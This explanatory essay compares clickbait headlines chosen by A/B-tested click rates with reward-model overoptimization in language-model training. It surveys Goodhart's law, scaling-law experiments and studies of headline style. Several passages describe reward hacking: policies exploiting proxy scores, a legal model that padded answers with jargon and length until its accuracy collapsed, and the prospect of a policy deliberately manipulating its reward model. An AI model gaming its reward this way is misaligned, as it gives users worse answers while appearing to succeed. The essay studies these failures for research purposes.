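# Clickbait drift and reward-model overoptimization: how far the comparison holds

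## What is being compared, and why?

Clickbait drift is a shift from headlines that inform readers to headlines that bait them, which critics often say happens when online publishers start choosing headlines by the number of clicks. Reward-model overoptimization can occur when engineers train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to score well with a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Past a certain point, the answers get worse by people's own standards even as their predicted approval keeps rising. In both cases, people want something that is hard to measure and pursue something easier to measure instead. How much people who train language models can learn from the history of headlines depends on how similar the two problems are.

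### One video, two captions

Early in 2011 Zach Wahls, a student at the University of Iowa, spoke about his two mothers at a public forum to oppose a measure against same-sex marriage. A video of the speech went online as "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" and did fairly well. The campaign group MoveOn later reposted it as "Two Lesbians Raised A Baby And This Is What They Got". HuffPost reported that the repost turned the video into a sensation, and *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) puts the result at 17 million views. The success encouraged MoveOn's Eli Pariser to start Upworthy, a site that became famous for such headlines and supplies much of the evidence about them.

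Far more people watched the video under MoveOn's caption, but that does not prove the caption was the reason. The Advocate's *Zach Wahls Speech Goes Viral Again* (2011) quotes a MoveOn staff member who had only "a strong hunch" about the framing, which is weaker evidence than showing the two captions to comparable audiences would provide. If the hunch was right, MoveOn's caption was better at getting people to press play. A viewer who wanted to know beforehand what the video contained could still complain about both captions, because one gave a name that meant nothing to strangers and the other broke off just before the point.

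The Laboratorium's *The Simple Distinction That Will Completely Change How You Think About Upworthy* (2013) distinguishes between interesting readers in a story and hiding what it says, which clickbait headlines do together. "What This Bullied Millennial Did Is Genius", a headline from an online generator, makes the reader interested in the millennial but hides what he did. "New Anti-Bullying Strategy: Gandhian Passive Resistance" hides nothing but is dull. "Millennial Flummoxes His Bullies by Quoting Gandhi" is interesting and hides nothing. The blog post objects only to the hiding, which deprives readers of what they need to decide whether a story is worth their time. One commenter replied that finding out is part of the pleasure, as with the punchline of a joke. Upworthy's editor-at-large added that people whom a headline let down would not return. One could therefore judge headlines by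 clicks, by whether they let readers make an informed choice, or by readers' satisfaction afterwards, and these standards may rank the same headlines differently.

### How editors choose by clicks

The usual measure is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times a site showed the headline. Most rates are small. In a pilot sample of Upworthy's headlines, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias found a mean of 1.33% and a median of 1.04%, so wording that adds half a percentage point brings in many more readers. Clicks are one kind of engagement, which covers all recorded user behaviour, including shares, comments and time spent.

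Publishers run A/B tests to find the better wording, showing readers different versions at random and comparing the results. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes how Upworthy did it. Staff made several "packages" for one article, each a headline with an image. When a browser requested a page, software picked one package at random, and a dashboard counted showings and clicks for each. An editor watched the numbers, stopped the test when satisfied, and published the winner across the site, or sometimes a different package that the editor preferred. Because readers are assigned packages at random, a large enough difference in clicks must come from the package. In one example from *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023), one headline reached a CTR of 12.3% and its rival for the same article reached 5.5%.

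However, the test measures nothing after the click. Upworthy's archive covers 538 million showings and 8.2 million clicks, but it does not record whether readers thought the articles were worth opening.

Upworthy's curators wrote 25 headlines for every item, cut the list to a few finalists and tested those, according to the company's *Why The Title Matters More Than The Talk*. Nieman Lab printed drafts for one story, including "Sarcastic Senator Steals The Show" and "Cool Senator Or The COOLEST Senator?", although the politician was a member of the House of Representatives. Upworthy told its writers: "Too vague, and nobody cares. Too specific, and nobody needs to click." They aimed for a curiosity gap, the difference between what a headline tells readers and what it makes them want to know. This rule has some support in psychology. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias cite laboratory work with trivia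 questions in which people were most curious when they gave their own guess roughly even odds of being right, and less curious when they felt sure or had no idea.

Writers often open the gap with forward reference, wording that points to something only the article supplies, such as "here's why" or "what she did next". In *Click bait*, Blom and Hansen (2015) analysed 100,000 headlines from ten Danish news sites and linked the habit to commercialization and tabloid style. They distinguish two forms: discourse deixis, where a word like "this" points to the coming text ("This is why you should..."), and cataphora, where a pronoun like "she" appears before the person it refers to. Scott, in a study of the parts of speech that clickbait overuses, explains that forward reference draws readers in because a phrase such as "this trick" prompts them to open a mental file on the trick but gives them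 almost no information to put in it.

Such wording need not be dishonest. A journalist who commented on The Laboratorium's post defended "in one chart", arguing that it helps readers to know they will get a chart and not a wall of text. Strictly speaking, clickbait is a headline that draws clicks by withholding or exaggerating what is in the article. Clickbait style is a set of measurable wording features common in clickbait (length, pronouns, "here's why"), and a headline can have all of them without misleading anyone.

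### How a language model learns from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for training chatbots. It relies on people picking which of two replies they like better, because nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply.

Engineers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They call it the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs for any prompt. The policy writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. The engineers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, which is typically another language model altered to output a single number. They train it until the response that people preferred tends to get the higher number. The reward model can then score responses that no person has read.

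There are two common ways to use the scores. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the policy doesn't change. It produces n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score, which is similar to what Upworthy did with its 25 drafts.

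Engineers use the KL divergence to measure how far training has moved a policy. For each output of the trained policy, they divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, take the natural logarithm, and average over outputs. The result is in nats. Zero means no change, and about 3 nats means that outputs are typically twenty times as likely as before. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual training loop penalizes this distance to keep the policy near its starting point.

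The same textbook calls a reward model "only a proxy for human preference". A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, and the gold score is the standard it approximates. Measuring the gold score properly would require human judgments at every stage of training, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained the proxies on its labels and used its scores as the gold score. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the gold score falls.

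For headlines, the proxy is clearly the click-through rate (CTR), but nobody has settled what the gold score is. The argument over Upworthy was largely about that question.

A proxy can fail because of estimation error or misspecification. Estimation error is the gap between a learned reward model's predictions and the judgements it was trained to predict, and more data can reduce it. Misspecification is the gap between what people measure and what they want, which more data does not reduce. Showing a headline another million times would give a more precise estimate of its click-through rate, but that rate would be no better a measure of readers' satisfaction.

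### Goodhart's law

This sort of problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by steering the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In his encyclopedia entry on the law, Goodhart recalls his surprise that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. He told a conference in Sydney that year, in what he says he meant as a "humorous, throwaway line", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

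Most people quote a later version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart credits it to Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities, while *Building less-flawed metrics* traces a very similar sentence to Keith Hoskin.

Neither wording of Goodhart's law literally implies that the thing people care about gets worse. For example, a measure of money can stop tracking inflation even if inflation doesn't change. Many writers still take the law to predict harm, and this is the source of much of the confusion about clickbait and language models.

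### Three claims under one name

The weak claim is that clickbait and overoptimization are both cases of a proxy becoming less reliable when it is optimized. An editor can learn something about an article's quality from its clicks while nobody writes for clicks, but less once everybody does. Similarly, a reward model's score is informative about ordinary responses, but less so about responses that training has pushed towards high scores.

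The middle claim is that both follow the same rise and fall. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, quotes a definition of overoptimization that requires the true objective to "get better, then get worse". For headlines, this would mean that early testing made them better for readers, by some standard other than clicks, and that further testing undid the gain.

The middle claim does not follow from the weak one, as a simple model shows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, and examines what happens when someone selects for high M. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only very weakly. When G and ξ are both normal, independent and equally spread out, half of every gain in M is a gain in G, however hard one selects. But if the discrepancy has a power-law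 distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest scores are mostly due to error, and among them a higher M goes with a lower G. So knowing that clicks are an imperfect proxy is not enough to tell whether pressure wastes effort or does damage, because that depends on how the errors are distributed.

The strong claim is that lessons from headlines carry over to supervising AI, so if a replacement for clicks worked on a news feed, a laboratory should expect its counterpart to work in training. A shared curve would not be enough to support this claim, because two curves can have the same shape but different causes, and a remedy has to act on the cause. A shared curve is not strictly necessary either, since advice such as "ask readers again after they have read the article" might transfer even if testing never improved headlines.

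### Who makes the comparison

Most published comparisons make only the weak claim. *What is Goodhart's law?*, an introductory text from the website AISafety.info, uses online articles as its first example. If clicks determine pay or search ranking, authors will choose sensational titles, and the click count may stop tracking quality. The text also applies the law to language models trained on a supervisor's approval, which may learn to produce what the supervisor believes is good. The explanation requires only that the law apply to both examples. Similarly, *Goodhart's Law*, a wiki page on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists a 2018 post about clickbait and the paper by Gao and colleagues under one heading.

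Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, start from the premise that "any metric is just a proxy for what you really care about". One of their first examples is the use of clicks as a proxy for what users like. They add that clicks favour the short term, because a click count misses the slow effect of an investigative article that took months to research. They then point out that training a deep-learning system consists of minimising a numerical cost, so the measure is the target by definition, and they expect AI to increase any risks of treating a measure as a target.

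Thomas and Uminsky's evidence is a series of cases from hospitals, schools, banks and video platforms. In one, English hospitals under a waiting-time target reported seeing 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients said so when asked. This measures the gap between a proxy and something closer to the truth, but only at a single point. The paper contains no curve and no data on headlines. It also distinguishes its subject from reward hacking, in which an algorithm games its own reward function, because Thomas and Uminsky are mainly interested in systems that mix human and algorithmic behaviour. Their remedies do lean towards the strong claim. They suggest using several metrics at once, for example, and cite a law firm that replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses. They draw this lesson for AI from organizations in general, not from headlines in particular.

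*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* goes further than the others. It argues that competitive pressure in a society corresponds to optimization pressure in an AI system, and that all the main difficulties of AI optimization also appear in competitive social systems. The claim is about process as well as outcome, but it mostly runs in the opposite direction from the strong claim, using research on AI to explain institutions.

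### Work without an answer key

Engineers can reward success directly on tasks that have a ground truth, meaning a correct answer or outcome to check the work against. For example, a computer can check a formal proof, and a program passes or fails its tests. Reward models are for tasks that are hard to judge automatically, which Gao and colleagues say include summarization, question answering and general assistance. Lambert treats the lack of a universally good reward function for chatbots as a basic premise of RLHF.

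Headlines belong with these tasks. No later event will show which caption for Wahls's speech was correct, and a panel of editors would only add another opinion. Yet publishers have spent years pursuing a proxy for headline quality in public, with human writers, real readers and randomized tests on a scale few other kinds of writing can match. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) argues that AI oversight needs ways to detect when its own instruments are losing fidelity, because replacing a failed test with a better one always comes after the failure. Newsrooms and platforms have already had to cope with a failing instrument, which is the best reason to take the strong claim seriously.

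Testing the middle claim requires knowing how strongly people optimized for the proxy, and what the proxy and gold scores were at each stage. Language-model researchers can collect all of this because they can build the gold standard themselves. No known study of headlines includes the gold score.

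## What do the overoptimization curves in language models show?

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of people to judge answers because neighbouring points on a curve of quality against optimization differ only slightly. People would have had to compare a very large number of answers to reveal the curve's shape.

### A model in place of the judges

The judge had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI had trained it on people's comparisons while developing InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions.

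Gao and colleagues had a language model with 1.2 billion parameters write pairs of answers to the same prompts, and always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, all smaller than the gold reward model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that the proxies are smaller because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and a small model imitating a large one falls short in a similar way.

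The researchers then optimized against each proxy in the two usual ways. For best-of-n, they sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO, a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. They rescaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a description of a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it gave its highest score to an answer about potholes, and the gold score was back up at 0.55. Scores for single prompts are often this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

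### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues measure how far a policy has moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so its root behaves more like an ordinary distance. If R is the average gold score and log is the natural logarithm, the curves follow

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

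The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains wear off. The gains wear off more slowly in the second formula because log d grows more slowly than d.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The other formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes. The alternatives that avoided this problem either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

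With best-of-n, nobody has to measure the KL divergence, because it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranking all the answers a policy could give by proxy score, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). One random answer is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n lands at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all fall below it. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, that average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

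### Where the peaks are

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gold score there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is β times that distance.

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 148 samples. The table shows values from this curve on both sides of the peak.

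| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The peak is quite flat. Sampling 1,000 answers instead of the optimal 148 would lose only 5% of the gain, and it would take 24 million samples to lose all of it. Choosing among 25 independent drafts, the number Upworthy's curators wrote, wouldn't reach the peak. The coefficients are made up, so these figures don't describe real headlines, but they do show that picking from a short list is a mild form of optimization.

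For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 nats. This longer distance fits Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to spoil them. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

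The same KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. If we can't use KL divergence to compare two ways of optimizing the same language model, we probably can't use it to compare a newsroom with a training run.

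### What moves the peak

Larger reward models helped a great deal. With best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly as the reward models grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size. With reinforcement learning, the same α fit every size and only β fell. The formula for the peak has β inside an exponential, so a small fall in β can move the peak a long way. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106 and raises the gold score there from 1.8 to 3.1.

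More data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though α and β followed no clear rule. This held only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold score, while four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

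Aouad and colleagues' theory explains why the returns diminish. In a simplified model where gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy that moves K nats can't gain more than σ√(2K), however good the data. With an amount of data M, the gain also can't exceed roughly σ√(2 log M), however far the policy moves. The smaller limit applies, so the distance worth moving grows with log M, and ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. They tested this on best-of-n and on reweighted samples of answers, but not on a policy in training.

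When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both peaked at almost the same distance, though a more capable language model could plausibly find a proxy's weak spots sooner. The larger policy gained less because it started from better answers. Two sizes are thin evidence about much stronger models, and they warn that the curves may no longer apply once a policy can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

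Engineers rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy close to its starting point. In these experiments, it worked like stopping training early. Penalized runs ended closer to the starting point, but at any given distance from it, their gold scores were no better than those of unpenalized runs. Their proxy scores were higher, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that other training settings might give a different result.

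Another option is to collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. If α and β stayed the same in each round and the distances added up, k rounds would give R = d(α − β log d + β log k). The peak would then be k times as high and occur at k times the distance. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula without testing it, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

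Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't cause the fall, because it only makes the gold score rise more slowly.

### The gold score is also a model's output

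The main weakness of these experiments is that the gold score also comes from a model. That model scored the answer about potholes above "A sponge", the usual solution to the riddle, and few people would agree. The falling curves show that the small models' scores stop agreeing with the large model's, but they don't show whether people would also have liked the answers less.

The design also treats the labels as correct by definition, so it captures estimation error but not misspecification. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that human labellers sometimes choose what only appears to match their intent. If the labels had been clicks, a language model that got every click would have counted as a complete success.

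### Curves with human judges

Two years earlier, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had reported a rise and fall in quality as judged by people. The team trained language models to summarize Reddit posts and varied the KL penalty to control how much each policy was optimized. Paid labellers then compared the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labellers' preference fell further below what the reward model predicted, until the two were negatively correlated. The extreme policies were far from anything the team would have used. One that they sampled from had a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the final policies.

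The same study tried best-of-n with ROUGE, a much older score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. Its rankings matched the labellers' choices in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the earlier models, but in only about 50%, which is chance, for models trained on human feedback. In one respect ROUGE resembles the click-through rate more closely than the learned reward models do, because both are simple counts, not trained to predict a judgement of quality.

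Stiennon and colleagues cite YouTube recommendations that promote clickbait as an example of what goes wrong when a system optimizes a rough proxy. They suggest that learning people's preferences directly could help, although their own experiment had shown that a reward model learned from those preferences can also be overoptimized.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found the same rise and fall when people supplied both the training comparisons and the final verdicts. To reproduce it with simulated annotators, they had to make the annotators' judgements vary. They suspect that inconsistent labels partly explain the strong overoptimization in the human data, because such labels produce a worse reward model. The labels in Gao and colleagues' experiments were entirely consistent.

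Human ratings also provide evidence about the first part of the curve. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) shows mathematically that the gain from a small amount of optimization is about Ad + Bd², where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. This is the best-of-n formula with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A equals √2 times the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings. The paper estimates A and B from some of the summaries, translations and stories in existing collections, then predicts how much the average rating of the remaining items would rise if items with high proxy scores were given more weight.

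The predictions were better than those from A alone. But Choi and colleagues tested only distances up to 0.1 nats, and they stress that a negative B means the gain is flattening and does not predict an eventual fall. So the evidence that people come to dislike heavily optimized text comes mainly from the two earlier studies.

Creative writing is closer to headlines than most of these tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model to predict which of two stories had more votes on Reddit, and used it to label data for smaller judges. They then trained policies to write stories that the smaller judges preferred. With one of these judges, the gold model's rating of the policy peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge was rated higher, at 542.

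Judges that wrote out their reasoning before deciding agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against judges that gave only a verdict reached a higher peak. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. Still, the result means that a judge's accuracy on existing text is a poor guide to what happens when a writer optimizes against it. The comparison with clickbait is odd here because the gold standard was a prediction of votes, which are themselves a form of engagement.

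### Training without a separate reward model

Many engineers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO) or similar methods, which adjust the policy itself so that preferred responses become more likely relative to rejected ones. One might hope that overoptimization would disappear without a separate proxy to exploit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries with DPO and two related methods, then used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. Models with a loose limit on this distance often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once,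 while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with one of the methods.

The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The rise and fall in win rates is therefore better established than the exact curve. The judge was a language model, as in most of this work.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to gaps in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. A policy that splits its choices equally between these two minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third response, which nobody has judged. Real prompts have an enormous number of possible responses, and almost all of them are unjudged.

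### When there is no rise

The curves in these experiments often rise and then fall, but an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce that shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer never does harm.

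*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under some technical conditions, the true reward from best-of-n and similar methods can change direction at most once as n grows. It can therefore improve steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or decline steadily. The paper calls the rise and fall "inevitable", but its theorem also allows the other three patterns.

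In their experiments, with proxies trained on labels from a larger reward model, the gold score rose and then fell in some runs. When a proxy was at odds with the gold score throughout, the best policy was the starting one. Since the true score has at most one peak, a program can find the best n from a sample of responses that have both proxy and true scores. Someone still has to supply those true scores, though the paper suggests that a stronger model could do it.

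Whether quality rises at first depends on how the proxy correlates with it among the outputs a policy already produces. In Choi and colleagues' formula, quality is initially flat if the correlation is zero and falls if it is negative.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions with known answers. They rewarded it using a proxy score based only on citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. On 84 questions kept out of training, accuracy fell from 50% after 15 training steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the proxy score rose. Accuracy before training, measured on a larger set of 320 questions, was also 50%, so there is no sign of an initial improvement. After all 476 steps, accuracy on the larger set was 7%.

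Most of that final collapse came from missing answers. The model had to put its yes or no at the end, but the reward for length pushed its responses up to a fixed limit, which could cut them off before the answer. The share of responses with a proper answer fell from 90% to 11%. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell how much of this drop came from truncation and how much from a learned habit of not committing to an answer.

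The early decline is also weak evidence on its own. It comes from a single training run, and the drop from 50% to 33% amounts to 14 questions. The proxy was a hand-made count of surface features, so the run did not test a reward model trained on human judgements. But it does show that a bad enough proxy may cause a decline after very little optimization. After 45 steps the policy had moved less than 0.01 nats, a tiny fraction of the distances in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

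## Have news headlines become more like clickbait?

News headlines have become more like clickbait in style. Since 2000, headlines on English-language news sites have become longer and more conversational, which brings them closer to Upworthy's. The large studies didn't measure whether headlines also mislead readers more often.

### Forty million headlines

*The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, using about 40 million headlines in two sets. The first has about 9 million from The New York Times, The Guardian, The Times of India and ABC News Australia, and covers roughly two decades, including the years when newspapers were still moving online. The second is the News on the Web corpus, a commercial collection of about 30 million headlines from news sites in 20 countries, starting in 2010.

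The researchers compared both sets with two benchmarks. Upworthy's headlines from 2013 to 2015 represent clickbait style. One of them, about a librarian who refused to lend a boy books because of his skin colour, ends "That Backfired For Her." Nearly 2.3 million titles of scientific preprints, which mostly just name their subject, represent the other extreme.

Software then looked for features that earlier studies had linked to clickbait or to higher click-through rates. It counted the words in each headline and checked for verbs, pronouns and wh-words such as "why" and "what". A parser classified each headline as a full sentence or a noun phrase, like The New York Times's "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers". Another program labelled the wording positive or negative, or neutral if its confidence score was low.

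For each feature, Nickl and colleagues ran a regression with the year of publication as the only predictor. For length, this means fitting a straight line to the number of words. For features that a headline either has or lacks, they used logistic regression, which assumes that

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × year,

where p is the probability that a headline has the feature. A positive b means that the feature became more common.

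Headlines grew by about a quarter of a word per year, which would add about five words over two decades. Verbs, pronouns and wh-words became more common in both sets. Noun phrases made up about half of New York Times headlines in 2000 and then declined steeply. Headlines also became more negative and less positive, while preprint titles did the opposite, so the change in tone isn't simply a change in written English.

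The trend was much the same in outlets of higher and lower journalistic quality. Nickl and colleagues grouped outlets using ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that scores news sources for reliability and political bias, and kept only those near the political centre. The higher-quality group included The Wall Street Journal, and the lower-quality group included the Daily Mail but not the least reliable outlets. The trend also held across sections of The New York Times, such as sports and world news. However, negative headlines and headlines written as full sentences increased more in right-leaning outlets than in others.

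The extra words in news headlines reflect a choice of style. A longer headline has more room for pronouns and verbs, but length alone doesn't explain their use. Preprint titles can be very long and still contain no pronoun or wh-word, while even Upworthy's shortest headlines usually have a verb. The researchers compared these kinds of text instead of controlling for length, because style also affects length. Adding "here's why" to a headline, for example, makes it longer.

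### What could have caused the change

A trend across years of publication could reflect anything that changed over the period, including A/B tests, fiercer competition and the space available for headlines. A long headline in print takes room from something else, but this is hardly a constraint on a website. The extra space alone could therefore have lengthened headlines, and New York Times articles also grew longer over the same period. Nickl and colleagues also cite a study in which journalists rewrote headlines for online readers and made them longer, although the extra length had no effect on clicks.

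Competition doesn't always make titles longer. As more English novels appeared in the 18th and 19th centuries, their titles shrank from plot summaries to a few catchy words, often just a character's name. Nickl and colleagues suggest that a book title had to be memorable enough to come up in conversation, while an online headline needs to hold attention only for a moment.

Because so many features linked to online success rose together, the researchers think headlines probably adapted to the online environment. However, they can't separate the effects of readers' preferences from those of writers' habits or the technology. The Max Planck Society's press summary, *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*, makes the stronger claim that headlines have become "increasingly focused on click-through rates". The study had no click data for any of the news outlets, so it can't show that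 clicks drove the change. Better and worse outlets showed a similar trend, which could mean either that they were all chasing clicks or that they were all writing for a medium with more room.

The data also have problems. The News on the Web corpus takes many headlines from an outlet in one year and none in another, so an apparent trend may come from a different mix of outlets. For example, the share of full-sentence headlines rose until 2018 and then fell across the whole corpus, but it clearly rose among outlets that supplied at least 500 headlines every year. The Australian headlines have no capitals or punctuation and may come from web addresses, which don't always match what readers saw. But the main trends also appear in The New York Times and in the News on the Web corpus without the four long-running outlets, so they don't depend on the Australian data.

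### The rise in negative headlines

*Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt, 2022) found a similar change in tone in 23 million headlines from 47 popular American outlets. A language model labelled each headline positive or negative, and the yearly average became more negative between 2000 and 2019. It also became more negative in the 18 outlets with headlines for every year, so the arrival of new sites such as Breitbart doesn't explain the change.

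The labels were reasonably good. On 1,120 headlines that people had also judged, the model agreed with them 75% of the time, while the people agreed with one another 80% of the time. The labels for particular emotions were much less reliable. Rozado and colleagues report that the share of angry headlines doubled and the share of fearful ones rose by 150%, but the model that labeled emotions matched people's choices only 39% of the time. People matched one another 36% of the time, and random guessing would have matched them 14% of the time.

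Errors in individual labels can cancel out in a large average. The researchers simulated this by applying the model's error rates to made-up headlines with a known trend. With 100 headlines a year the trend was lost, but with 10,000 it reappeared for every emotion except surprise. The simulation assumed that the error rates stayed the same over time. If the model misread the chattier headlines of 2019 more often than the terse ones of 2000, averaging would not correct for it.

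Headlines became more negative at a faster rate after 2010. Rozado and colleagues point out that Facebook added its like button and Twitter its retweet button in 2009, and that media companies began testing headlines soon afterwards. They speculate that publishers saw negative headlines spread further and wrote more of them. The timing of the turning point is also uncertain, because it is based on only 20 yearly averages.

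Brogly and McElroy (2025), in *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, tracked 175 grammatical features in 451 million headlines and links from 2016 to 2023. They found lasting changes in 91 features after ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot arrived. But those features had also changed after the dates of earlier models, including Gopher, which the public could never use. Only 13 features changed after the newer releases and passed a comparison with the earlier dates. If headline style is always shifting, a change soon after an event is weak evidence that the event caused it.

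News also began growing more negative before the web. *(Almost) 200 Years of News-Based Economic Sentiment*, a working paper based on 200 million pages of American local newspapers, finds that coverage has become more negative in every state over the past half-century. It measures economic sentiment in whole newspapers, so it can't be compared directly with a study of headlines. Clicks may have sped up the trend, but they can't have started it, because it was under way decades before anyone could count them.

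### What clickbait detectors found

Other researchers have used software to classify whole headlines as clickbait or not. Princeton CITP's *All the News That's Fit to Change* describes about 2.5 million headlines from the front pages of 25 news sites, starting in June 2015. On most of the sites, the software classed at least 10% of headlines as clickbait. That share had not changed about a year later.

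The program learned from BuzzFeed headlines as examples of clickbait and New York Times headlines as examples of non-clickbait, so it measures how closely a headline resembles BuzzFeed's. The post's examples of clickbait include The Wall Street Journal's "Think Tax Time Is Tough? Try Being at the IRS", an alternative to "Wait Times Are Down, But IRS Still Faces Challenges".

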